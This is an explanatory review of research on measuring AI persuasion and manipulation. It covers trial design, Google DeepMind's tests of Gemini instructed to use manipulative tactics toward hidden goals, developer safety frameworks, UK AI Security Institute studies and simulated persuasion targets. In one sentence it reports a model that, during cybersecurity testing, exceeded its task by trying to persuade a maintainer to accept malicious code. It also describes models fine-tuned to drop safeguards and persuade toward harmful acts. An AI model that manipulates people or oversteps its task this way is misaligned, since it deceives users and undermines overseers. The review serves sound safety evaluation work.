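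At least one team has run a micro-randomised trial with language models, though not on persuasion. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) studied 25 psychotherapy students who practised on simulated patients. After each session, software randomly chose one of four review activities. The students rated one combination of AI feedback and written reflection 1.29 points more useful than the simplest activity on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.29 to 2.29). The trial shows that the method can detect a large effect in a very small group. However, students rated only 91 of the 171 sessions, and the software randomised between conversations, not between messages.

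No published experiment appears to have randomised a language model's persuasive tactic at every turn. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, came closer than most by planning an event for a particular turn. In five-turn conversations, GPT-4.1 encouraged 480 people in Japan to eat more healthily. In three of the four groups, a second AI agent joined the conversation as another target of persuasion and expressed scepticism at first. In two of those groups, it said at turn 3 that it was convinced. Participants' acceptance jumped at that turn in these two groups, but not in the group where the agent kept expressing scepticism.

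Part of the jump may have been recovery, because in the first turns people with a sceptical companion were less accepting than people who talked only to the persuader. By the end, neither group with a convinced companion had changed its attitudes significantly more than people without one, so the jump doesn't mean that the convinced companion made persuasion stronger overall.

### When the questions change the answers

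Asking people to rate their beliefs after every message may change the beliefs researchers are trying to measure. Someone who has just answered 60 may stay near 60 to seem consistent, or may think harder about the issue than they would in an ordinary chat. PersuasionTrace notes that repeated questions may lead people to stabilise their answers. If so, some of the 44 people whose ratings barely moved may have changed their beliefs more than their ratings show.

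*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) analyzes 7,200 ratings from 240 people, who repeatedly reported how strongly they expected an AI assistant to be right. It separates inertia, when people leave their rating unchanged, from learning. A persuasion study can at least report how often people repeat their previous rating exactly.

To check whether repeated questioning affects the results, researchers can ask a random half of the participants about their belief after every message and the rest only before and after the conversation. If both halves finish with the same average belief, the extra questions probably had little influence on the total change. They could still have altered how beliefs changed along the way. To test that, researchers can ask each person in another group once, at a randomly chosen turn, and compare the average trajectory from those answers with that of the group asked after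 every message.

Costello and colleagues also tested whether the order and wording of the questions mattered. They asked some people to rate their conspiracy belief before explaining their evidence for it instead of afterwards, and asked others to rate a statement that left out their specific evidence. The AI reduced belief about as much in both cases. This suggests that order and wording had little effect, but these tests don't show whether repeating a question affects the answers.

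Sasaki and Inaba avoided interrupting the conversation by showing people their own messages afterwards and asking how far they had accepted the persuasion when they wrote each one. But people who know they ended up convinced may remember agreeing earlier than they did.

When the target is a language model, researchers can easily ask about its beliefs without affecting what it does next. In *BayesBench* (2026), software adds the question in a way that leaves no trace in the conversation. Researchers can't do this with a person, but they can hide the person's ratings from the persuader. The ratings would show a chatbot after each message whether it was persuading the person, which is information it wouldn't have in an ordinary conversation.

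### People who stop early

When people can choose when to stop, long and short conversations involve different kinds of people. Suppose 50 receptive people have moved by 10 points after two turns and 50 resistant people by 2, an average of 6. Then 30 of the resistant people leave, and nobody else changes their mind. The average among those still talking rises to

(50 × 10 + 20 × 2) ÷ 70 = 7.7 points

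A graph of the average rating at each turn would make persuasion appear to continue after it had stopped. Researchers can avoid this error by averaging the change from each person's own previous rating, which is zero for everyone in this example.

The bias can also favour short conversations. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a model labelled each sentence of a debate as one of six moves, such as making a claim, asking why or conceding. A debate ended when one side conceded the other's main claim or withdrew its own, so the shorter debates were often decisive.

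Ending a conversation as soon as the person agrees can mislead researchers about when persuasion happens, because the last turn will look decisive whatever the persuader said earlier. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to identify the turn in each transcript at which the target was persuaded. In one set of dialogues it was usually the last turn, while in another these turns were spread across the middle and later parts of the conversation.

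The simplest remedy is to fix the length of the conversation. In *Talk2AI* (2026), people had four weekly conversations with a model, each ten turns long. This makes the conversations comparable, but people who would normally have left have to keep talking, and they may stop paying attention. Alternatively, researchers can randomly assign people to a maximum of, say, three or eight turns and take a final rating from everyone, including those who stop sooner. Comparing the assigned groups then gives the effect of allowing a longer conversation.

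In a turn-level experiment, the software randomizes only people who are still in the conversation, so the comparison at each turn is fair even if many others have left. The result applies only to those who stayed. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) similarly defines effects only for moments when a person is available. If a tactic makes people leave at once, the ratings that would have counted against it are never collected, so the exit button should lead to one last question that asks for the rating.

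### People who drop out of the study

People who leave the study give no final rating, and in the HPV vaccine trial more people left when given a chatbot than when given the government material. Researchers should report early exits and dropout separately for each group. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gives the share of people in each version who pressed a button to end the chat early, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) checks for unequal dropout in both of its experiments. The number of people lost can be small, as in Costello and colleagues' second experiment, which excluded 26 people for lack of a final rating and analysed 903.

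Excluding participants can have the same effect as dropout. PersuasionTrace removed people whose messages averaged under 10 characters or whose replies took less than five seconds on average. This is a reasonable way to catch careless participants, but a dull persuader may get more one-word answers than an interesting one. If so, the rule removes some of the people the dull persuader failed to persuade. Repeating the analysis with everyone included would show whether the exclusions change the result.

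When final ratings are missing, researchers can calculate how far the missing people could change the result:

error in a group's average = share missing × (average of those who stayed − average of those who left)

Nobody knows what the missing participants' final scores would have been, but researchers can try a range of values. If 5% of a group are missing and would have finished 20 points lower than the rest, the group's observed average is 1 point too high. That error would hardly matter for a 9-point persuasive effect, but it could account for most of a 1.5-point gain from adaptation.

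## Tests for manipulation before a model is released

Some AI developers test for manipulation when deciding whether a model is safe to release. Google DeepMind does this partly through experiments with people, which Akbulut and colleagues describe in detail. They ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of subject (public policy, finance or health) and country. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,749 were in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India.

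### Hidden goals, manipulative tactics and slanted cards

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated a proposal, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with an annual cash payment. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum of money between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects.

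The researchers then randomly assigned about a third of the participants to each of three groups. In two of the groups, people chatted for at least five turns with Gemini, which had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to favour the risky fund. For the manipulation group, the researchers also instructed Gemini to use particular manipulative tactics. For the hidden-goal group, they didn't mention these tactics and instructed it not to deceive people or invent information. The card group used no AI and instead turned over information cards that favoured one option.

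Afterwards, everyone gave their view again. People who started out neutral or on the side that Gemini or the cards favoured counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. People who started on the other side counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. These measures miss a lot of movement. Someone who went from 10 to 45 counted as unchanged, while someone who went from 49 to 51 counted as flipped.

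The researchers also measured behaviour by asking people to sign a petition or speak to an adviser. In the policy experiments, people could also give some of their bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaign group. In finance, they could stake an extra dollar or pound on their investment plan, and in health, they could exchange some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

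| Outcome | Manipulation group | Hidden-goal group | Card group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: gave money | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: staked money | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
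| Health: gave up money | 11% | 10% | 10% |

On policy, both AI groups changed their beliefs and signed petitions significantly more often than the card group, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. In finance, both AI groups changed their beliefs and staked money more often than the card group. In health, the only outcome more common in the manipulation group than in the card group was reversing a belief, and the hidden-goal group was significantly less likely than the card group to strengthen its views.

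Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. In finance, 316 people in the manipulation group strengthened their view and 328 did not, compared with 99 and 489 in the card group:

odds ratio = (316 ÷ 328) ÷ (99 ÷ 489) ≈ 4.8

The same ratio was 1.5 for policy and 1.0 for health, and Akbulut and colleagues conclude that AI manipulation was most effective in finance. However, the cards strengthened the views of 17% of people in finance and 58% in health, where the researchers had written them as reviews from a focus group. In the manipulation group, more people strengthened their views in health (59%) than in finance (49%). If the finance cards had worked as well as the health cards, the same finance conversations would have had an odds ratio of about 0.7, making them appear less effective than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the cards may explain part of the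 difference between subjects. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable when discussing health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious.

In the finance tests, people staked the extra money on their own final plan, whichever fund it favoured. A conversation could therefore raise the number who invested by making them more confident or helping them understand the funds, even if it moved no money towards the fund Gemini was promoting.

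Other evidence on donations is mixed. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) found that people made similar donation decisions whether they had discussed them with a chatbot, another person or nobody, but they judged the chatbot more convincing than the human advisers. That chatbot acted as an adviser, while Claude, which raised donations in the Save the Children experiment, was instructed to persuade people to donate.

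### What the cards and the country comparisons can show

The comparison with cards measures the effect of the whole conversation, so it can't show how much came from adapting to replies. The study also had no group that chatted with Gemini when it had no hidden goal, so some of the difference from the cards may come from discussing the choice with a chatbot. A company deciding whether to release a model may only need to know the total effect. But a developer trying to reduce that effect would need to know its source, because limiting the length of replies would help much less if Gemini's advantage came from adaptation than if it came mostly from the volume of text.

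Results differed greatly between countries. Those in India differed significantly from those in the US or UK in 22 of 24 comparisons. On both policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their views but more likely to take action or give up money. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their policy views and to donate. Otherwise the US and UK were fairly similar, with no significant difference in 7 of the 12 comparisons in the paper's appendix (the text gives the figure as 9 of 14).

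Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results on manipulation from one country may not apply in another. This is plausible, but their tests comparing countries are weak evidence for it because they pooled the experimental groups, apparently including people who had only read cards. If Indian participants were more willing to sign petitions in general, the tests would show a difference even if Gemini had the same effect everywhere. The policies and funds also varied by country. A better test would calculate the difference between the AI and card groups in each country, then compare those differences.

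### Counting tactics and measuring their effects

A model's propensity to manipulate is how often it uses manipulative tactics, and its efficacy is how much people change after talking to it. To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model check each of Gemini's replies in the policy experiments for eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt, false urgency, and blaming or disparaging other groups. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies in the manipulation group and 8.8% in the hidden-goal group, where Gemini had not been instructed to use them.

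The manipulation group encountered these tactics more than three times as often as the hidden-goal group, but its members were only slightly more likely to change their minds. On policy, 56% strengthened their views compared with 55%, and 49% flipped compared with 46%. The margin of error on the difference in flips is about six points either way, so the extra tactics may have had no effect or a fairly large one.

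The manipulation group did change significantly more in some other cases. In health, 55% flipped, compared with 41% of the hidden-goal group. Manipulative tactics may be the reason, but the researchers counted them only in the policy experiments, where they had checked the judge's accuracy. The two sets of instructions also differed in that only the hidden-goal version told Gemini not to make things up.

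The results for individual tactics were no clearer. People were less likely to change their beliefs when Gemini appealed more often to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on people's sources of information. None of the tactics was significantly associated with what people did afterwards. These correlations have the problem described in the previous section, because Gemini may have used fear and guilt mostly with people who were already resisting.

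Tests that only count manipulative tactics in transcripts can misjudge how much a model influences people. On policy topics, such a test would rate the manipulation version of Gemini more than three times as dangerous as the other version, even though the two changed people's minds about equally often. It could also pass a model that has a lot of influence but uses few manipulative tactics.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial at Anthropic, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts to study a dataset with the help of an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each of four decisions about the analysis, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts chose it 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they justified their choices later, 77% repeated the agent's arguments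 and only 15% mentioned the agent. A test that counts manipulative tactics would probably have found very few. However, the analysts may have gone along with the agent without being persuaded, because both options were reasonable and agreeing was easiest.

Propensity is still worth measuring. Akbulut and colleagues consider manipulation harmful even when it fails, because it tries to bypass a person's reasoning. Propensity also matters a great deal at the extreme, since a model that refuses to make a case can't persuade anyone of it. But it is hard to measure well. The automated judge classified 95% of clear examples correctly, but matched human labels on only 57% of a harder set. On a small sample of those harder cases, its agreement with experts was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary people agreed with the experts even less, so the definitions of the tactics may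 be part of the problem.

### How developers use the evidence

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need special safeguards. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes situations over the course of interactions with the model, likely causing severe harm. Because the threshold is defined by effects on people, counting a model's manipulative tactics can't establish whether the model meets it.

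The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, says the company will assess a new frontier model before its first external release. It sets an "alert threshold" below the level considered dangerous. If a model reaches the threshold, experts examine how close it is to the dangerous level. They may then add safeguards, or raise the threshold if they think the danger is still distant. Google can release a model that has reached the dangerous level if it judges that safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. In making that judgment, it considers, among other things, whether other companies already offer similar models with few safeguards.

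Later versions of a model need a full assessment only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the original case for release. Google may check this with shorter tests, including automated benchmarks. Automated tests are a weak check for manipulation, because a new version could become more persuasive without using more of the tactics they count.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the manipulation threshold as exploratory and says Google used tests of this kind on Gemini 3 Pro. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about 15 pages to manipulation, more than to either cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. These pages cover the assessment against the threshold and independent testing by outsiders. A later chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and weapons but none on manipulation.

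Other developers have treated the risk differently. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Google's document, tracked persuasion as one of four severe risks in December 2023. OpenAI removed persuasion in an April 2025 revision and said it would deal with the problem in other ways, such as its rules for model behavior and a ban on using its products for political campaigning. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set formal thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but not for persuasion. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes harmful manipulation among the dual-use abilities it assesses, alongside weapons and cybersecurity.

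The companies' methods have varied, as have their policies. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro in multi-turn conversations with real people and measured what those people then believed and did. OpenAI assessed o1 mainly by how persuasive its messages seemed, and Anthropic's 2024 test used single messages. Anthropic's trial with analysts involved extended work with an agent, but the company published it as research, not as part of a release decision.

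### The UK AI Security Institute's programme

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has a team that studies how AI influences people. Its review *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), published in December, covers dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants over two years. These include the 2025 experiments on political persuasion and the contests between AI and expert humans, both described earlier.

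In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published in December 2025, Gausen divided the team's subject into deception, persuasion and "relationship-seeking", which means encouraging people to treat a model as a companion. She put the number of participants at nearly 100,000, which seems to count some people more than once, because many took part repeatedly in the 2025 political experiments.

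Gausen lists five ways to test for influence, roughly in order of cost:

- checking whether a model refuses requests to influence people
- automated conversations with simulated users
- attempts by experts to make the model misbehave
- analysis of real chat logs after release
- randomised trials with people

Developers mostly use the first two because they are cheap to repeat for every model. But Gausen argues that randomised trials are the best way to measure influence, because influence depends on the person, the setting and the length of the exchange. An automated test can show that a model produces persuasive arguments, but not whether they change anyone's mind. Google DeepMind's results support her argument, since how often a model used manipulative tactics was a poor predictor of how many people changed their views.

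In the institute's study of AI companionship, about 3,500 people talked to AI systems over a month. Researchers adjusted the models' internal activity to make some seek a relationship more strongly than others. People came to want the conversations more while enjoying them less, and they became most attached to models that sought a relationship only moderately. Someone reading the transcripts would probably have expected the most relationship-seeking model to create the strongest attachment.

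In another set of studies, 16,000 people played games in which they had a financial or other incentive to keep information from an AI partner. Gausen reports that AI systems were better than humans at getting people to reveal it. This ability can help a persuader adapt, because finding out what someone is holding back gives it more to respond to. But the ability doesn't carry over to every setting, since o3 failed to discover what its target wanted in the policy game described earlier.

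Randomised trials can't replace automated tests for every purpose. A new model may be only slightly more persuasive than the last, and by the earlier sample-size calculation, detecting a difference of 1.5 points takes about 1,570 people per group. Few developers would run a trial of that size for every minor update. Some questions also concern only the model's behaviour, so a transcript is enough to answer them. For example, RealityTest, an automated benchmark the AI Security Institute released in June 2026, checks whether systems admit to being AI when people ask.

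Trials are also limited by their control groups. A regulator can use the institute's large persuasion experiments, like Google DeepMind's, to learn how much a model can influence people, but not whether it does so by reacting to what they say.

### What EU law requires

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age, disability or poverty. Both bans apply only where the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Article 5 doesn't require developers to test for manipulation before releasing a model.

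The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to doing so. The European Commission published this voluntary code in July 2025 to help developers comply with other parts of the Act. For the most capable models, it names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Signatories must evaluate the model, decide whether the risk is acceptable and report to the EU's AI Office. The code doesn't require trials with people. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework three months before it made this commitment to assess manipulation.

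The law focuses on significant harm, which researchers can't ethically cause in an experiment, so Akbulut and colleagues used small stakes, such as a $3 bonus. Someone who gives up a dollar after a chat might be much more careful with their savings. But a real manipulator could keep working on the same person for months. A regulator therefore can't use the experiments to estimate how likely significant harm is, but can use them to find out which of two models influences people more.

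### Should developers test persuasion before release?

One argument for testing is that persuasion can be a step towards other harms. An AI system that can't break into a computer might talk an employee into letting it in, and Gausen points out that such persuasion could play a part in the theft of a model or in humans losing control of one. During the AI Security Institute's own testing in the summer of 2026, a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its task and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

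Testing before release also gives developers time to act on what they find. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. When the models were allowed to lie, they could raise belief as well as lower it. Telling a model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to try. A test could show whether these protections work or need strengthening. Testing before release matters most for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw them later.

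Sceptics doubt that AI persuasion measured in experiments carries over to the real world. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuaders, the effects should be visible by now, and that there is no evidence of them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks influence may be harder to achieve outside experiments. Experimenters pay people for their attention, while a political chatbot first has to get someone to talk to it.

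This is a good reason not to treat an experimental effect as a forecast of harm, but a weaker reason not to test. A developer needs to know what a model could do before anyone uses it that way, and hidden influence in private conversations would be hard to detect from outside. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, shares the doubts about real-world influence but argues that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. If so, more measurement would be useful even to sceptics.

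Presenting a lot of facts was the most effective strategy in the 2025 British experiments, so the ability to persuade may be inseparable from the ability to inform. Making a model less persuasive in general might therefore make it worse at explaining vaccines or correcting conspiracy theories. This favours restricting particular uses, as OpenAI does, over limiting persuasive ability.

But a company has to test such restrictions to know whether they work. A useful test would give the model a hidden goal or a false claim to defend, leave its ordinary safeguards on, and measure how often it complies and how much it sways people when it does. Google DeepMind's hidden-goal group comes close to this. Adding a group that talked to the same model with no hidden goal would show how much of the effect came from the goal.

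## Simulated targets and how closely they match people

An experiment that needs 1,570 people per group is too slow and expensive to repeat for every new version of a model. Many evaluators therefore replace the people with simulated targets, which are usually second language models told to play someone who disagrees with the persuader. Two models can hold thousands of conversations overnight, including on subjects that would be unethical to try on people, such as joining a terrorist group. Developers also need simulated targets to train a persuader, because training takes far more conversations than volunteers could supply.

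Simulation could also make it easier to measure how much adapting to replies increases persuasion. Unlike a person, a simulated target can be reset to exactly the same starting point, so a researcher can test an adaptive persuader on it and then a fixed script. But the result applies to people only if the simulated target reacts to messages as people do.

### How a simulated conversation works

Suppose an evaluator wants to test a chatbot on the driving charge. The evaluator prompts a second model to play a man whose mother can't manage the bus to her hospital appointments, and who rates the charge at 20 out of 100. The two models exchange messages for a set number of turns, and software then asks the second model to rate the charge again. If it answers 60, the chatbot scores 40 points.

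Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, used a version of this loop in which the target model gives its own opinion instead of an assigned one. It rates a claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support), and the persuader always argues for the claim. The persuader gets one argument in the short version and up to four in the long one, which ends early if the target reaches 5. The score is the share of the available distance that the target moved:

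normalised change = (final − first) ÷ (5 − first) if agreement rose

normalised change = (final − first) ÷ (first − 1) if agreement fell

A target that goes from 2 to 4 scores 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. The formula puts targets with different starting points on one scale, but it also gives a step from 4 to 5 three times the weight of a step from 2 to 3.

The tests covered 961 matters of opinion and 817 false claims, and used models released between 2023 and 2024. In the longer conversations, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o were the most persuasive, about 30% more so than Claude 3 Haiku. Persuaders did better with four arguments than with one, and most had their largest effect with the first two. As in many of the experiments with people, the longer conversations contained more arguments as well as more chances to react, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of adaptation.

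Models' reports of their own beliefs can be unreliable. When Bozdag and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B about the same claims repeatedly, its original rating matched its most common answer only 16% of the time. The larger models were much more consistent. On false claims, targets also became less supportive at the final question, which reminded them of the exact claim. The researchers think some targets had convinced the persuader to change its position and had been reporting agreement with the new one.

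Human annotators read 125 of the conversations and judged whether the target agreed, disagreed or was neutral. Their judgments matched the target's own rating 76% of the time. This shows that the ratings usually fit what the target wrote, but not that a person would have changed their mind. Anthropic's 2024 experiment is a more relevant comparison because people read the arguments in that study. Both studies ranked Claude 3 Opus first, Claude 3 Haiku second and Claude 2 last. However, three models can be ranked in only six ways, so a simulator that answered at random would produce the same order one time in six.

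*Persuade Me if You Can* also ranks models by how easily other models persuade them. Other tests, such as DuET-PD, measure only this susceptibility. DuET-PD checks whether a model keeps its correct answers when someone argues against them and gives up its wrong answers when someone corrects it. The target in these tests doesn't need to resemble a person, because they measure the model's own behavior. The same conversation can therefore be good evidence that a model is gullible but poor evidence that its partner would persuade people.

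### Scores that depend on the target

Cheng and You measured persuasion on a seven-point scale, using 475 claims from debate sites and earlier studies. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target, none of the seven persuaders gained more than 0.23 points on average in a single round. Over three rounds, the best persuader, DeepSeek-R1, gained 1.27 points. This is more than three times its single-round gain, so the later messages seem to have been more effective than the first.

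The size of that advantage depended heavily on which model played the target. The table gives DeepSeek-R1's average gains.

| Target | One round | Three rounds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 1.27 | 1.04 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.48 | 1.81 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.71 | 1.06 | 0.35 |

Someone who tested only Llama would conclude that a single message hardly works and that conversation is essential, while someone who tested only Mistral would conclude that one message produces most of the effect. Llama 3.1 8B also gave very inconsistent ratings in *Persuade Me if You Can*. Cheng and You asked 45 people to review 149 of the conversations, and the reviewers generally found the target's changes of opinion reasonable. But a change can look reasonable to a reader even if few people would have made it.

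In *A Thousand Faces*, Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou (October 2026) try to make simulated targets harder to persuade by giving them more detailed reasons for their views. For their benchmark, they wrote 1,000 characters for 200 topics, with five characters disagreeing about each topic for different reasons. They give the example of two people who both find camping exhausting and want a restful weekend. One remembers a leaking tent, and the other remembers doing all the shopping, driving and cooking. Offering a better tent answers only the first person's objection.

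The benchmark, called ATF-Persu, is much harder than its predecessors. Zhuang and colleagues tested a strategy, based on Cheng and You's work, that estimates the target's position and adapts its arguments to it. With DeepSeek as the target, the strategy succeeded in 89% to 100% of conversations on three older benchmarks, compared with 37% on ATF-Persu. Prompting the persuader without this planning succeeded in 20% of conversations on ATF-Persu.

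The richer characters may not be the only reason for the drop. ATF-Persu counts a success only if the target explicitly accepts the point and has no remaining conditions, while the older benchmarks kept their own instructions and rules for success. Results also depended on which model played the characters and judged the outcome. The same strategy succeeded 49% of the time with GPT-5 nano in those roles and 10% of the time with Qwen3.6. The persuaders weren't tested on real people, so we can't tell whether 10%, 37% or 100% is closest to how often they would succeed with them.

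In another of the benchmark's measurements, a language model rated how fully people and simulated targets put their thoughts and feelings into words, on a scale from 1 to 10. People in real conversations about charity averaged 4.0, compared with 5.0 for ATF-Persu's characters and 5.6 for those of an older benchmark. A target that explains its reasons more fully than people do gives the persuader more to react to. Since the gain from adaptation depends on how much targets reveal, simulations with very talkative targets may exaggerate that gain.

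### Testing whether a model will try

A simulated target doesn't need to be very realistic if the question is only whether a model will try to persuade. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Attempt to Persuade Eval, a test from the research organisation FAR.AI that covers 600 topics, from harmless opinions to mass murder. GPT-4o plays someone whose belief in a statement starts between 0 and 20 out of 100, and the model under test is told to change that person's mind over three turns. A judge model then classifies each of the persuader's messages as an attempt or not, and another model checks for refusals. The target's final belief doesn't affect the score.

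GPT-4o tried to persuade the target on 59 of the 100 most harmful topics, but it refused every time the researchers asked it for help with the same acts. Its safety training evidently covered requests for help with a crime better than requests to talk someone else into one. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, it tried to persuade the target on at least 93% of topics in each of the five harmful categories. These results are for models from 2024 and 2025, and some newer models are more cautious, as GPT-5.2 was in the conspiracy experiment described earlier.

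Changing the target had a fairly small effect on this test. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced GPT-4o as the target, the rate at which GPT-4o, as the persuader, attempted persuasion in its first message rose from 64% to 71%. The judge agreed with human labels 84% of the time, but it was much worse at grading how hard a model was trying to persuade. On a 100-point scale, its scores tended to cluster at certain values, such as 85, whatever the true level, so Kowal and colleagues kept to a yes-or-no judgment.

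They also found that attempts to persuade became less common over ten turns of simulated conversation, as the two models drifted onto other subjects or began to flatter each other. A persuader's effect might therefore level off in a long simulation because the persuader had stopped arguing, even if more arguments would still have moved the target.

### Simulated targets compared with real people

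The most direct comparison suggests that models are much easier to persuade than people. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) had about 1,200 Americans either read a statement about climate change and plastic waste or discuss the subject with a chatbot. They repeated the study with a simulated copy of each person, based on that person's survey answers, and with 1,200 invented characters. After adjustment for starting beliefs, final belief in climate change on a 100-point scale was 7.5 points higher among the copies than among the real people, and 11.1 points higher among the invented characters.

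The strategies that looked best in simulation tended to look worst with people, which is a more serious problem than overestimating every effect. Across the four strategies in this study, the final scores of the invented characters and the real people had a correlation of −0.91 for support for climate policies and −0.89 for belief in climate change. With only four strategies, even correlations this strong could be chance.

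Doudkin and colleagues had chosen those four strategies by trying seven on 15,000 simulated participants. One strategy they dropped was presenting scientific information. In the 2025 British experiments with people, presenting facts and evidence was the best of eight strategies. The simulation may have led Doudkin and colleagues to drop the strongest strategy without testing it on people, although the two studies covered different subjects and outcomes.

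In this study, the standard chatbot raised belief in climate change by 3.2 points more than the static statement did, and the personalised chatbot by 1.5 points more. But these estimates pool real people with the two simulated groups, whose beliefs shifted much more, so they are poor evidence that conversation persuades real people more than a static statement does.

Simulated participants can resemble people on average without responding to persuasion as people do. In *Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents* (2025), the simulated participants' average survey answers were close to those of people in earlier studies, though mostly a little higher. But their attitudes and intentions had a correlation of 0.96, which leaves almost no room for approving of something without planning to do it, as people often do.

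*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) looked at individual arguments instead of averages. It used ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark replies that change their mind. Eight models played the original poster and judged pairs of replies in which only one had changed the real poster's mind. The models saw each reply separately and were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement with the real posters ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4o mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

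Some of this error is unavoidable. A model that has read only one post has incomplete information about the person who wrote it, and another person might not have done much better. Posters may also have ignored some replies that would have convinced them. But the models also erred consistently in favoring replies that stayed close to the original post, while people were more likely to change their minds when a reply introduced new material. The models also agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people.

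All of these comparisons rely on what people say about their opinions. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) uses data on what people bought. A Chinese matchmaking service used an AI sales agent to talk to parents about finding partners for their adult children, and 793 of the 2,790 conversations ended in a payment. At up to three points in each of 374 conversations, a language model generated the parent's next message from the conversation so far. A model then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-point scale from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4).

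The simulated parents showed more interest than the real ones. Among parents who never bought anything, 25% of real messages were resistant, compared with 14% of simulated ones. In one case the real parent wrote "Busy", while the simulated parent asked how much the service cost. The gap was especially large after a sales pitch, when 45% of real messages and 75% of simulated ones showed the parent considering a purchase. A persuader would therefore seem better at pitching in simulation than it really was.

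The simulated parents were less realistic for parents who eventually didn't buy than for those who did. Telling the model that it could be uninterested or impatient made it more resistant in both groups, but left the gap between them almost unchanged. Chen also concludes that the simulator can't predict which parents won't buy and that better instructions won't fix this, but the data support this conclusion less well.

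Even a perfect simulator would show such a gap, however. Suppose 100 parents have had identical conversations so far. Half are about to say they are busy and won't buy, and half are about to ask the price and will. A simulator that sees only the conversation should say "busy" half the time. It will then look too interested beside the non-buyers and too reluctant beside the buyers. The average error over all customers is a fairer measure. About 72% of the service's customers didn't buy, and with the new instructions the simulator was 0.10 steps too interested for them and 0.19 steps too reluctant for buyers:

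0.72 × 0.10 − 0.28 × 0.19 ≈ 0.02 steps

The same calculation gives an average error of 0.31 steps for the original instructions, so the new ones removed nearly all of it. That is encouraging for people who build simulated targets, but the test covered only one message at a time, and small errors could add up over a whole conversation.

A simulated target can also be too hard to persuade. In the policy game described earlier, OpenAI's o3 did far better with people than with a program playing the same role.

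### Training a persuader on simulated targets

In training, a developer rewards a model for whatever changes the simulated target's answer. If a tactic works on the target but wouldn't persuade a person, the model still learns to use it. With the simulated parents above, it would probably learn to pitch harder.

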